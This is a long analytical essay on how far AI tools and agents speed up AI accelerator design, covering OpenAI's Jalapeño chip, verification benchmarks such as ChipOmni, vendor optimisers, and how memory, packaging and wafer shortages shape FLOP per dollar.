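Choosing an architecture is harder when an accelerator combines several chiplets, smaller dies that can each suit a different part of the workload. Simulating one candidate can take tens of minutes, so a search may cover only a few dozen.

Conventional search programs use only a candidate design's final score and a few other numbers. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to read the simulator's full report. One agent finds the part of the workload that causes the most delay, another works out why, and a third proposes a change to the hardware.

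In one example, two chiplets divide the work of one step in a language model, and there are 324 possible designs. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that predicts good candidates from past scores, tried a large arithmetic array with too little memory beside it. That design scored very badly, so the program avoided all large arrays for many rounds and needed 86 evaluations to find the best design. A language model searching the same designs identified the bottleneck calculation from the first report, gave the chiplet handling that calculation both a large array and enough memory, and found the best design in five evaluations.

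In larger tests, Beacon lowered a combined measure of delay, energy and cost by 25.1% to 93.5% compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. If that measure multiplies the three quantities, improving each by about 9% is enough for a 25% reduction. All the methods had the same small number of evaluations, which favours a program that starts with knowledge of computer architecture. The conventional methods might catch up with more time.

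Beacon's comparison also leaves out human architects, who read simulator reports in much the same way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents can save architects' time than that they find better chips. The agents also choose from a fixed list of settings, such as memory size and the order in which data moves through the arithmetic units. They can't add a new number format or a new kind of instruction, and such innovations produced much of the past growth in FLOP per dollar.

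### Why verification is harder to automate

An agent can easily check whether a layout meets its timing target, because a tool calculates the answer. Confirming that a circuit has no bugs is much harder. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Most circuits have internal memory, so their behaviour also depends on earlier inputs.

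Thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of computing hours a year to run millions of tests, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026). A billion hours would keep about 114,000 processors running all year. AI can write tests faster, but the computing time to run them still costs money.

Fixing a bug in silicon may require new masks and months of waiting, whereas software developers can patch a bug after release. Suppose a repeat tape-out takes six months. If an agent saves three months of design work but raises the chance of a repeat by 50 percentage points, the expected three-month delay cancels the saving. At the recent growth rate, a six-month delay leaves buyers with 18% less FLOP per dollar on any given date than they would have had without it.

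Verification also limits the gains from automating other work. If verification takes 70% of a project's effort and agents do all the rest, the same engineers can complete only about 1.4 times as many projects.

If an agent that writes its own tests misreads the specification, it may make the same mistake in the circuit and in the test, and the faulty circuit will pass. Suppose a fifth of the agent's bugs come from such misreadings, and its tests catch none of these but 95% of the rest. Then 24% of all bugs escape, compared with 5% if an independent tester caught 95% of every kind.

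Krishna and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing their processor with Spike, which others had written. Ding and colleagues gave their agents a correct C++ version of each calculation and kept the final tests hidden. Both approaches need a trustworthy reference. RISC-V has one because many organisations use the same public instruction set. The team behind a new accelerator, however, has to write its own model of what the chip should do, and that model can contain mistakes too.

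The ChipOmni study tested agents on verification. In some tasks, agents had to write assertions, which are statements that must always hold, such as "a full queue never accepts another item". A proof tool then tried to confirm or refute each assertion on 83 existing designs. In other tasks, agents had to write test programs for 156 small circuits. To measure how useful these checks were, the researchers planted bugs in the designs and counted how many the checks caught.

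| Measure | Baseline | ChipOmni |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions the proof tool confirmed | 54.7% | 57.8% |
| Assertions the proof tool refuted | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Planted bugs the assertions caught | 10.2% | 18.3% |
| Test programs that accepted a correct circuit | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| Test programs that matched a reference test on planted bugs | 44.8% | 50.5% |

The assertions missed more than four-fifths of the planted bugs, even though 95% of the assertions had valid syntax. A third of the assertions were false for the design they described. If that design was correct, engineers would waste time looking for a bug that didn't exist. Nearly half of the test programs would cause the same problem by rejecting a correct circuit. On assertions based on experts' own descriptions, Wang and colleagues found that their system did slightly worse than the plain language model, getting 78.1% exactly right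 compared with 82.2%.

The results for test programs come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably do better. The assertion results are less likely to be outdated, since they come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. But the system wrote only one set of assertions for each design, whereas a verification team would keep adding checks until they covered the parts that earlier checks had missed.

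### How far the tests are from a commercial accelerator

The circuits in these studies are tiny. Design Conductor's processor core occupies 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches, so about 300,000 copies would fit on the largest die a lithography machine can print. ChipOmni's whole system has fewer cells than one large block of a Google TPU. In a bigger chip, many more blocks can interfere with one another, and each simulation takes longer. Ding and colleagues found that slow simulation already hampered their agents on one task by leaving little time to try alternatives.

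Process technology also differs. Design Conductor used ASAP7, a 7-nanometre process model that researchers use but no factory offers. Eland and colleagues laid out their circuits for a 130-nanometre process. They reported savings of up to 36% in area and 70% in power, but the comparison was with benchmark circuits from the 1980s. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) is closer to current practice, with 165 custom circuit layout tasks on processes from 180 down to 3 nanometres. It found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve a model's score. If that holds for chip design in general, buying more computation for the same model will speed up research less than the timeline models assume.

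Commercial teams keep their RTL, bug records and factory rules private. Zang and colleagues count scarce data among the main obstacles to chip-design agents. Public benchmarks may therefore underestimate what agents can do inside a company such as Nvidia, which can give them decades of its own designs. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* calls existing designs the most effective input an agent can have, and most of the RTL in a new chip is reused.

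The low pass rates could also rise quickly. VerilogEval went from a research challenge to nearly solved within a few years, and several of the failures in the newer benchmarks have ordinary software fixes, such as saving valid designs or giving agents a stable way to call each tool. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026), in *Special Research Session*, likewise see the remaining obstacles mainly as problems with the systems around the models, including memory, evaluation and verification. Higher pass rates would make design cheaper and faster, but would not by themselves make the resulting accelerators better than those engineers design now.

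## What happened when AI helped to build real chips

The agents in those benchmarks worked alone on small circuits. In industry, engineers choose the architecture, supervise the agents and fix their mistakes, so a finished chip is a better test of what AI adds to a real project. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference accelerator. OpenAI designed the architecture, and Broadcom helped turn it into a chip that TSMC could make.

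### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says its first chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes no comparable chip has been developed faster. Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, mentions also hearing 16 and 19 months. All three counts probably end at the same tape-out, in November 2025, and start at different points.

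| Start of the count | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work with Broadcom | April 2024 | 19 |
| First hires | July 2024 | 16 |
| "Initial design" | February 2025 | 9 |

The 16-month figure comes from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which visited OpenAI's laboratory. The 19-month figure fits a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a podcast recorded a month before tape-out (OpenAI, 2025), he said the two companies had been designing the chip together for about 18 months.

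A lot of work therefore came before the nine months. Shan and colleagues say design began in mid-2024. By that October, OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers and was working with Broadcom and TSMC, according to Fortune (2024). The nine months probably cover the detailed design, after the team had decided what kind of chip it wanted.

How much time the project appears to have saved depends largely on when the count starts. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, credits OpenAI with halving the usual development time. That holds if nine months is compared with the 18 to 24 months that *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a note by the consultancy Futurum Group, calls fast for a leading accelerator. But Futurum counts from the concept, and by that measure Jalapeño took at least 16 months. The team then saved two to eight months, or zero to five if the count starts when the work with Broadcom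 began.

Getting a chip two to eight months earlier raises FLOP per dollar on a given date by 7% to 30% at the recent growth rate. This is well below the 65% in the earlier illustration, which took the nine months at face value. Not all of this gain is due to AI, since OpenAI itself lists Broadcom's experience and close work between its hardware and software engineers as reasons for the speed.

### What the AI tools did

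Futurum Group quotes Ho as saying that his engineers start hundreds of agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents follow the same loop as in the benchmarks, but experts decide what to build, set the tasks and judge the results.

The clearest measured benefit is in the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance made the vector units 8% smaller and the matrix engines 10% smaller. The new versions were also faster and used less power, although OpenAI didn't specify the voltage and temperature for the comparison.

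If matrix engines are 10% smaller, designers can fit 11% more of them into the same space. If power and memory could keep up, the chip's peak speed would rise by 11% at almost no extra cost, which is about three months of progress at 49% a year. OpenAI used the space this way, to put more computing power on the chip. Making the die smaller instead would have been worth much less. It would have cut production cost by under 1%, even if matrix engines filled half the die and logic made up 15% of that cost.

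These percentages compare the final circuits with earlier versions of the same circuits, which human engineers would also have improved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke on the OpenAI podcast of "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised, but he didn't think the models had found anything human designers couldn't have. He said that when experts looked at a change afterwards, it was usually already on their list, behind perhaps twenty other things, and they would have needed another month to reach it.

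If that is right, the team would have designed the same circuits without AI and shipped the chip slightly later. A month's delay lowers FLOP per dollar by about 3%, so AI's contribution to these circuits was worth something like 3% rather than 11%. But Brockman's estimate of a month was offhand, and a team with a fixed deadline might have shipped the larger circuits instead. His account suggests that this team would have, because as the deadline approached, the engineers let the optimisation continue rather than stop to inspect the models' changes.

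OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware, with significant gains. This is a vendor's claim, but AMD's design team has decades of experience, so easy savings should be scarcer there than in a first chip.

### Jalapeño against Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with two Nvidia Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, on three models with public weights. The main measure is tokens per second per kilowatt of rated chip power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by a chip's rated power gives tokens per second per chip, which OpenAI considers less useful.

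| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Ratio per watt | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

Jalapeño thus does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the GB300, but less work per chip. A GB300 costs around $43,000, so a Jalapeño would have to cost no more than about $33,000 to match its performance per dollar of chip on Kimi. OpenAI probably pays much less than that, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit.

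The advantage is far larger when users want very fast answers. The GB300's highest speed on DeepSeek R1 was 169 tokens per second for each user, and at that speed Jalapeño delivered 104 times as much throughput per kilowatt. Nvidia's system is least efficient at that speed because it can serve very few users at once, so the figure describes only one part of the market. But that speed may be what matters for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps in sequence, and FLOP per dollar doesn't capture it.

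Blackwell is also an old chip to compare with Jalapeño. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. So does Nvidia's Rubin, which was already reaching customers when OpenAI published its results. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the proper comparison. They find that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results from July 2026, and almost exactly as many per dollar of total ownership cost.

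Jalapeño may be better than that tie suggests. Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, and Jalapeño's didn't. Shan and colleagues say this technique usually cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. If Jalapeño gained as much, it would be well ahead, but that is a projection. Rubin's software was immature too, so its figures should also improve.

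The tests have other weaknesses. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis confirmed runs in the laboratory but didn't run its full set of benchmarks. Each test used a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, which is much easier to tune for than the long exchanges of an agent. The models weren't the largest or newest available. The chips were engineering samples, so the results give little evidence of how a data centre full of them will perform. TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* adds that Jalapeño can't train models, so even a large gain would make only part of AI development cheaper.

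### How much of the result came from AI

Much of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell follows from the chips' specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists Jalapeño at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, against 15 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300. Jalapeño therefore performs 1.8 times as many operations per rated watt. Its measured advantage over the GB300 at peak throughput was a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, so the specifications alone could account for it.

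Those specifications depend heavily on the manufacturing process and memory that OpenAI gets from suppliers, and it would have had both even if its engineers had never used a language model. TSMC makes Jalapeño on a 3-nanometre process, a generation ahead of Blackwell's. HBM4 gives each chip 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly twice the GB300's 8 and almost four times as much per watt. Generating text one token at a time depends mostly on that bandwidth.

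Nvidia's Rubin uses the same process as Jalapeño, and its dies are of similar size. One Rubin die has a peak speed of 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and Jalapeño's is 23% lower. Each Rubin die runs at 900 to 1,150 watts, so Jalapeño's peak speed per watt is between equal to Rubin's and 26% higher. By the usual measure of hardware progress, the AI-assisted design is not well ahead of Nvidia's. Nvidia also uses AI tools, so this doesn't compare design with AI to design without it.

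Jalapeño does look different in its architecture. Each of its 64 groups of cores has its own slice of memory nearby, and most data stays there instead of crossing the chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the chip's matrix engine in the same family as the TPU's, in which the model's weights stay in place while data flows past them. OpenAI also chose one balanced chip for every phase of a request. ServeTheHome, drawing on OpenAI's slides, explains that separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers would each sit idle part of the time while still drawing power. People who knew what their models needed made these decisions, and no source credits them to an AI.

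AI's contribution looks largest in software. Every new model needs kernels, the low-level programs that map its calculations onto the chip. Within two months, OpenAI had used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models running well, although none had been in the original plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, kernels written by AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. If such parts took half the running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some response speeds in under two weeks.

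They attribute Jalapeño's lead over Rubin mainly to this faster software work and don't think Nvidia's hardware is inferior. These gains need no tape-out and reach existing chips at once, so a forecast should count them separately from gains in chip design. A model that includes them under software efficiency shouldn't count them again under hardware. But AI programming also influenced the chip's design, since OpenAI gave it a clear, predictable structure partly so that AI could program it, and could accept hardware that people would find tedious to tune.

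The result per dollar also depends on the supplier's profit margin. Broadcom's margin is high but lower than Nvidia's, and Shan and colleagues say this explains part of the cost advantage, but not all of it. They point out that Meta and Microsoft had the same incentive and longer-running chip programmes, which have not succeeded.

All of this is inferred from parts of the project, because nobody has built Jalapeño both with and without AI. A proper test would give two equally good teams the same specification, budget and factory process, and let only one of them use AI. At perhaps $500 million a chip, no company will pay for that, so no real chip has a version designed without AI to compare it with. This is the main weakness of all the evidence from real products, and it could lead us to underestimate AI's effect as well as overestimate it. For example, AI might have prevented a long delay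 that doesn't appear in any figure. Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip comes faster. That would help a little, but a second chip should come faster anyway, since the team now exists and can reuse much of the first.

### From tape-out to data centres

Whatever AI saved before tape-out, most of the wait came afterwards.

| Stage | Date | Months since first hires |
|---|---|---|
| First hires | July 2024 | 0 |
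| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| Tests on first silicon begin | about May 2026 | 22 |
| First published benchmarks | August 2026 | 25 |
| First deployment (planned) | end of 2026 | 29 |
| Most output (planned) | end of 2027 | 41 |

Design took 16 of the 41 months, or nine of 34 on OpenAI's own count. If AI halved the 16 months, most of the chips would arrive in about a fifth less time. Even if the design took a day, 25 months would remain between tape-out and the bulk of production, because a new customer has to qualify the chip and secure memory, packaging and factory capacity.

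Some design work continued after tape-out. By August 2026 a revised version was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt. The nine-month figure excludes the work on this revision.

Rubin shows how much the stages after tape-out depend on the company. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and was shipping systems to customers by August 2026. OpenAI was then still testing samples of Jalapeño, a gap that a faster design process would not have closed.

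OpenAI's first steps toward deployment have been small compared with its plans. In October 2025 Altman spoke of 10 gigawatts of systems, with installation starting in late 2026. By August 2026 the company expected to deploy only a limited number that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports negotiations over about 300 megawatts in a leased data centre, which is 3% of the original plan. A rack of 128 chips with its host computers needs about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power at most 240,000 chips. If OpenAI built no others, a $500 million design would add about $2,100 to the cost of each chip.

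### Google, Nvidia and the tool makers

Google has tried AI on the same kind of circuit. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. In the 2025 white paper that introduced the system, Google DeepMind reports applying it to the Verilog for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU team confirmed that the circuit still worked and adopted the change for an upcoming chip.

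According to the white paper, the ordinary synthesis tools, which run later in the process, found the same saving independently. The finished chip would therefore have been no larger without AlphaEvolve, and the benefit was having cleaner code earlier. The same paper reports a more useful result in software, a 23% faster kernel that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. As with Jalapeño, AI helped more with programming the chip than with making it smaller.

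Nvidia's best figures concern labour. Every new factory process needs a new library of standard cells, and Bill Dally said in 2022 that producing one had taken about ten people most of a year. He said an internal program called NVCell could lay out 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of GPUs, leaving people to do the rest. NVCell uses reinforcement learning to repair violations of the factory's rules. Nvidia's researchers reported in 2021 that for over 90% of the simpler cells, its layouts were at least as small as the existing ones.

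Ten person-years at $400,000 each come to $4 million, under 1% of a $500 million design. The saving in calendar time could be worth more, since layout can't start in earnest until the library exists. Building the library quickly also lets engineers try several cell styles with the factory before either side commits. Nvidia hasn't shown that any GPU came out sooner as a result.

The tool makers claim larger gains. Synopsys sells DSO.ai, which searches through the settings of its layout tools. In 2023 the company announced that customers had used it for 100 commercial tape-outs, and it advertised more than three times the productivity and up to 25% less power. Cadence launched a competing product, Cerebrus, in 2021 and promised up to ten times the productivity and 20% better power, performance and area. These are vendors' claims about their best cases, usually measured against a customer's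 earlier result with the same company's tools.

The Synopsys announcement includes more informative figures from one customer, SK Hynix, which reported that DSO.ai cut the area of the cells in one project by 15% and the area of the whole die by 5%. The rest of the die holds parts that the optimiser can't shrink, such as memory arrays and external connections. A 5% smaller die is a significant saving for a company that makes millions of chips, but even if the buyer received the whole saving, it would equal only six or seven weeks of progress in FLOP per dollar.

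Such optimisers have been on sale since the early 2020s, so the 49% annual growth since 2023 already includes whatever they contribute. Agents are newer. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, describes seven specialised agents due for general release by the end of 2026, which is too late to have affected any accelerator now on the market.

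### Whether whole projects have improved

If AI tools had made chip projects much faster or more reliable, industry surveys should eventually show it. The EDA company Siemens commissions a survey from Wilson Research Group every two years, in which engineers report, among other things, whether their last chip worked well enough to go into production without a repeat tape-out. The share of projects that achieved this fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, the lowest in two decades of surveys. Three-quarters of the projects in the 2024 survey were behind schedule.

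This is poor evidence that AI tools do harm, because chips became more complex over the same years, many companies with little experience began to design their own, and respondents differ from one survey to the next. But the figures do show that the optimisers of the early 2020s did not transform the average project. Most of those tools improve layout, while functional errors arise earlier, in the specification and the RTL, so even a much better layout tool may not reduce them.

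The 2024 survey came too early to measure the effect of the agents that Ho describes, which work directly on verification, but it provides a baseline. If agents remove the main bottleneck, the share of chips that succeed at the first attempt should rise within a survey or two, unless companies use the extra capacity to attempt harder designs on tighter schedules.

### Two forecasts from 2021

When Google published its work on AlphaChip in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked people with hardware experience how much automated chip design would matter. He guessed that it would not matter much. He expected layout optimisation to raise FLOP per dollar by about 10% in the first year, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third, as the easy improvements ran out. If the gains kept halving each year, they would compound to 21%, or about six months of progress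 at the recent rate. He thought design time might fall a lot, but suspected that ramping up production was the real bottleneck.

One respondent, who had worked on software for designing hardware, thought the potential gains were much larger and would come mainly from developing chips faster. If a company could have the equivalent of a TPU within days of inventing a new kind of model, instead of years, every new idea in AI could have its own hardware. The respondent estimated a possible speed-up of 2 to 50 times for existing kinds of work and 10 to 1,000 times for new ones.

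Kokotajlo's guess has held up better so far. For layout alone, it was probably too high, because AlphaChip's shorter wires can add so little to FLOP per dollar. For AI-assisted circuit design more broadly, his first-year figure almost exactly matches the 11% more matrix engines that Jalapeño fits in the same space, though that gain came four years later and 11% is an upper estimate. He also seems to have been right about production.

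The larger forecast has not been properly tested. It depended on producing custom chips within days, and Jalapeño took 16 months to reach tape-out. Jalapeño also runs transformers, which GPUs already handle well. The respondent expected smaller gains for these models and thought TPUs might already be within a factor of four of the practical optimum. Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell, which is just short of even the bottom of the range, and much of that gain came from newer memory and a newer process. A fairer test would need a new type of model that runs badly on GPUs, and a factory that could deliver chips for it before researchers had moved on.

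A chip engineer who answered the same question predicted that if AI saved companies a month, they would spend it improving the design instead of shipping the chip early, because they were used to releasing chips at a steady pace. OpenAI's engineers did much the same when they left the optimiser running until the deadline.

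## Manufacturing costs, bottlenecks and learning curves

Most of Jalapeño's wait came after tape-out. Designers also have no direct control over most of an accelerator's production cost. TSMC and the memory makers set the prices of the main parts, and their factory capacity determines how many accelerators can be built. Better design can still affect cost and output, but the size of the effect depends on which part is scarce.

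### What an accelerator costs to make

Epoch AI breaks down the B200's production cost as follows. The table adds each part's share of a $35,000 selling price, the middle of the reported range.

| Part | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
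| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and test (remainder) | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |

For the logic dies, Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield, the share of dies that work, is about 60%. A wafer holds about 64 dies of the B200's size, so roughly 38 work and each working die costs about $440. The memory costs more because the chip carries 192 gigabytes at around $15 a gigabyte.

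These costs include the suppliers' profits. *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports a gross margin of 66.4% for the third quarter. That figure is an average over everything TSMC sells, but if it applied to the B200's two dies, TSMC would spend about $300 to make them, less than 1% of what Nvidia charges for the chip.

Epoch AI finds that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Newer chips carry more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a price rise of just over $3 a gigabyte would add as much to the chip's cost as its two logic dies do.

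Component prices have been rising in 2026. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* notes that Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending plan included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its own plan by $10 billion for the same reason. Wafers are also getting more expensive. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites industry sources who expected TSMC to charge up to 15% more for 3-nanometre wafers in the second half of the year. The full 15% increase would add about $135, or 2%, to the production cost of a chip with the B200's cost structure.

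### What limited production in 2025, and what limits it now

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the same four companies had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It concluded that packaging and memory, not logic dies, had limited AI chip production. A more detailed version of the estimate, published in May, gives 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for logic.

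Suppliers of HBM and CoWoS packaging had sold out, which is evidence of a shortage. AI companies' high share of the supply doesn't prove one by itself, because factories make both products almost entirely for AI chips, and AI companies would use most of the supply even in a glut. Logic was different because phones, PCs and network equipment use the same wafers as AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but nobody else had a large supply of HBM to give up.

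The bottleneck also moved during the year. The table shows the four companies' share of world supply, from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

| Quarter | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Early 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Late 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging bottleneck eased because TSMC nearly doubled its capacity in a year, while memory supply tightened as Nvidia moved to chips that need far more memory. The 64% figure for late 2024 is low largely because Chinese companies were still stockpiling HBM ahead of American export controls. The quarterly figures are rough because Epoch AI infers them from company revenues and assumed delays.

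By late 2026, memory, leading-edge chip production and packaging were all in short supply. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC could not meet demand in September for its two newest processes or for packaging, so the earlier easing in packaging supply was brief.

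Logic wafer supply has become a tighter limit because newer accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, use the 3-nanometre process. On Epoch AI's figures, the AI wafers made in 2025 would have taken up about 27% of 3-nanometre output if all of them had used that process. AI chip companies can still outbid other buyers, but demand that started at 10% of all advanced wafers and doubled every year would exceed total 2025 output in just over three years. After that, growth in the number of chips would depend on new fabs.

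TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the company doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached the planned level. But it is now building several more 3-nanometre fabs and converting 5-nanometre equipment to the 3-nanometre process.

### Prices when chips are scarce

When factories can't make more of something, its price depends on what buyers will pay. Suppose memory makers produce enough HBM for 5 million accelerators a year, and buyers want exactly 5 million at $35,000 each. A design tool then cuts the production cost of each accelerator by $300. If the seller lowered its price to $34,700, buyers would want more accelerators, but there would still be only enough memory for 5 million. The seller earns an extra $1.5 billion a year by keeping the price at $35,000, so FLOP per dollar doesn't change.

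A design that makes each chip faster has a different effect, because it increases the amount of computation on sale. Suppose every accelerator does 15% more computation with the same memory. Sellers can charge more per chip, but they also have to find buyers for 15% more computation. Economists describe the outcome with the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%:

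price of computation ∝ (total computation supplied)^(−1/ε)

If ε is 2, computation becomes 7% cheaper and each chip sells for 7% more, so FLOP per dollar rises by 7% instead of 15%. If ε is 1, chip prices stay the same and FLOP per dollar rises by the full 15%. The elasticity for AI chips is uncertain, but AI developers as a group receive 15% more computation in both cases. In a model that multiplies FLOP per dollar by spending, the rest of the gain when ε is 2 appears as higher spending (1.07 × 1.07 ≈ 1.15), which a forecaster who holds budgets fixed would miss.

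A chip designer's suppliers can take some of the profit from scarcity. Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price by Epoch AI's estimate, though its margin on whole servers is probably lower. But Nvidia can't sell a chip without wafers and memory, so its suppliers can ask for a larger share. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about using its bargaining power. If a better design makes each wafer more valuable, TSMC can charge more for it.

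Buyers would get more of the savings once supply caught up with demand, because sellers would have to compete for customers. Forecasts should therefore assume that cheaper design has little effect on prices in 2027, but can assume a larger effect in 2035. The end of a shortage could also produce a large jump in FLOP per dollar on its own, as in the earlier calculation with a 50% profit share.

### Getting more from the scarce part

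The cost table makes chip design look unimportant, but this conclusion is too strong when one input limits production. The number of accelerators depends on whichever input runs out first:

chips = smallest of (HBM supply / HBM per chip, packaging supply / packaging per chip, wafer supply / wafers per chip)

total computation = chips × computation per chip

A chip design that needs 10% less HBM for the same performance would save $290 in memory and about $75 in failed packages on a B200, which together come to 1% of the selling price. But if memory limits production, the same HBM supply would make 11% more chips. These would provide 11% more computation, equal to about three months of progress at the recent growth rate.

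If memory is the only part in short supply, Nvidia could pay up to about $160 a gigabyte for it and still break even on an additional B200. The chip brings in $35,000 and needs about $3,500 of other parts, which leaves $31,500 for its 192 gigabytes. That break-even price is roughly eleven times the price in Epoch AI's model, which explains why customers would offer to finance a memory maker's factory. It also means that an architecture search using the contract price will choose designs with too much memory.

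Smaller logic circuits are worth much less when memory limits output. If AI tools shrank the B200's dies by 10%, Nvidia would save about $90 a chip but couldn't make more chips. If 3-nanometre wafers were the limit instead, it could make 11% more. Area savings from tools such as PrefixRL have therefore become more valuable as the supply of logic wafers has tightened, although the savings demonstrated so far are tiny. OpenAI filled the space freed in Jalapeño with more matrix engines, which avoids part of the problem because each package does more computation without another memory stack.

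Nvidia's recent designs need almost as much memory per unit of peak computation as earlier ones. The GB300 has nearly four times the H100's peak performance, but it also has 3.6 times as much memory. Each gigabyte therefore supports only about 10% more peak computation than on the H100, while each logic die does about twice as much. This was reasonable, because language models need both the capacity and the bandwidth. A design that saved memory would have to change how the chip uses data. For example, it could store each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 8, or keep more data on the logic die and reuse it.

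Packages have also been growing. TSMC already makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a round wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size and 5 of the largest. Larger packages let designers add dies and memory without waiting for smaller transistors, but they use packaging capacity faster. To control the cost, TSMC is working on a method that uses rectangular panels, which waste less space than round wafers.

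So the objection is right that design matters beyond its share of cost, and the effect can be ten times larger than an estimate based on the cost saving. But only designs that save whatever is scarce at the time have this larger effect, and the bottleneck moved twice in two years. A chip that takes two years to develop may reach production after the shortage its architects had in mind has ended. Faster design would help architects respond to the shortage they face at the time.

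### How long manufacturing takes

Some manufacturing delays apply to every chip, and others apply only when the industry needs more capacity. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with process times from Wong and colleagues and the dates TSMC gave in October 2026.

| Step | Typical time | Could better chip design shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 3–4 months | Very little |
| Wafer tests and cutting | 1–4 weeks | Very little |
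| Packaging, final assembly and test | about 8 weeks | Very little |
| Repeat tape-out after a bug | about 6 months | Yes, by preventing the bug |
| Raising yield on a new product | several quarters | Partly |
| Equipping a finished fab building | about a year | No |
| Building and equipping a fab | about 1.5 to 5 years | No |

Even if design were instant and the first version were correct, the unavoidable steps would take five to seven months in total. Existing factories can then switch to the new chip quickly. Nvidia's B300 made up 63% of the company's unit sales by the end of 2025, the chip's first year on the market.

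Adding capacity takes much longer. TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, and production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. By October 2026, the building was complete and workers were installing the machines. TSMC can move faster in Taiwan, where it expects a newly approved 3-nanometre fab in Tainan to start production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the announcement. Money alone can't remove these delays. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, but its finance chief said equipment was in short supply.

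New fabs also start with lower yields. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area)

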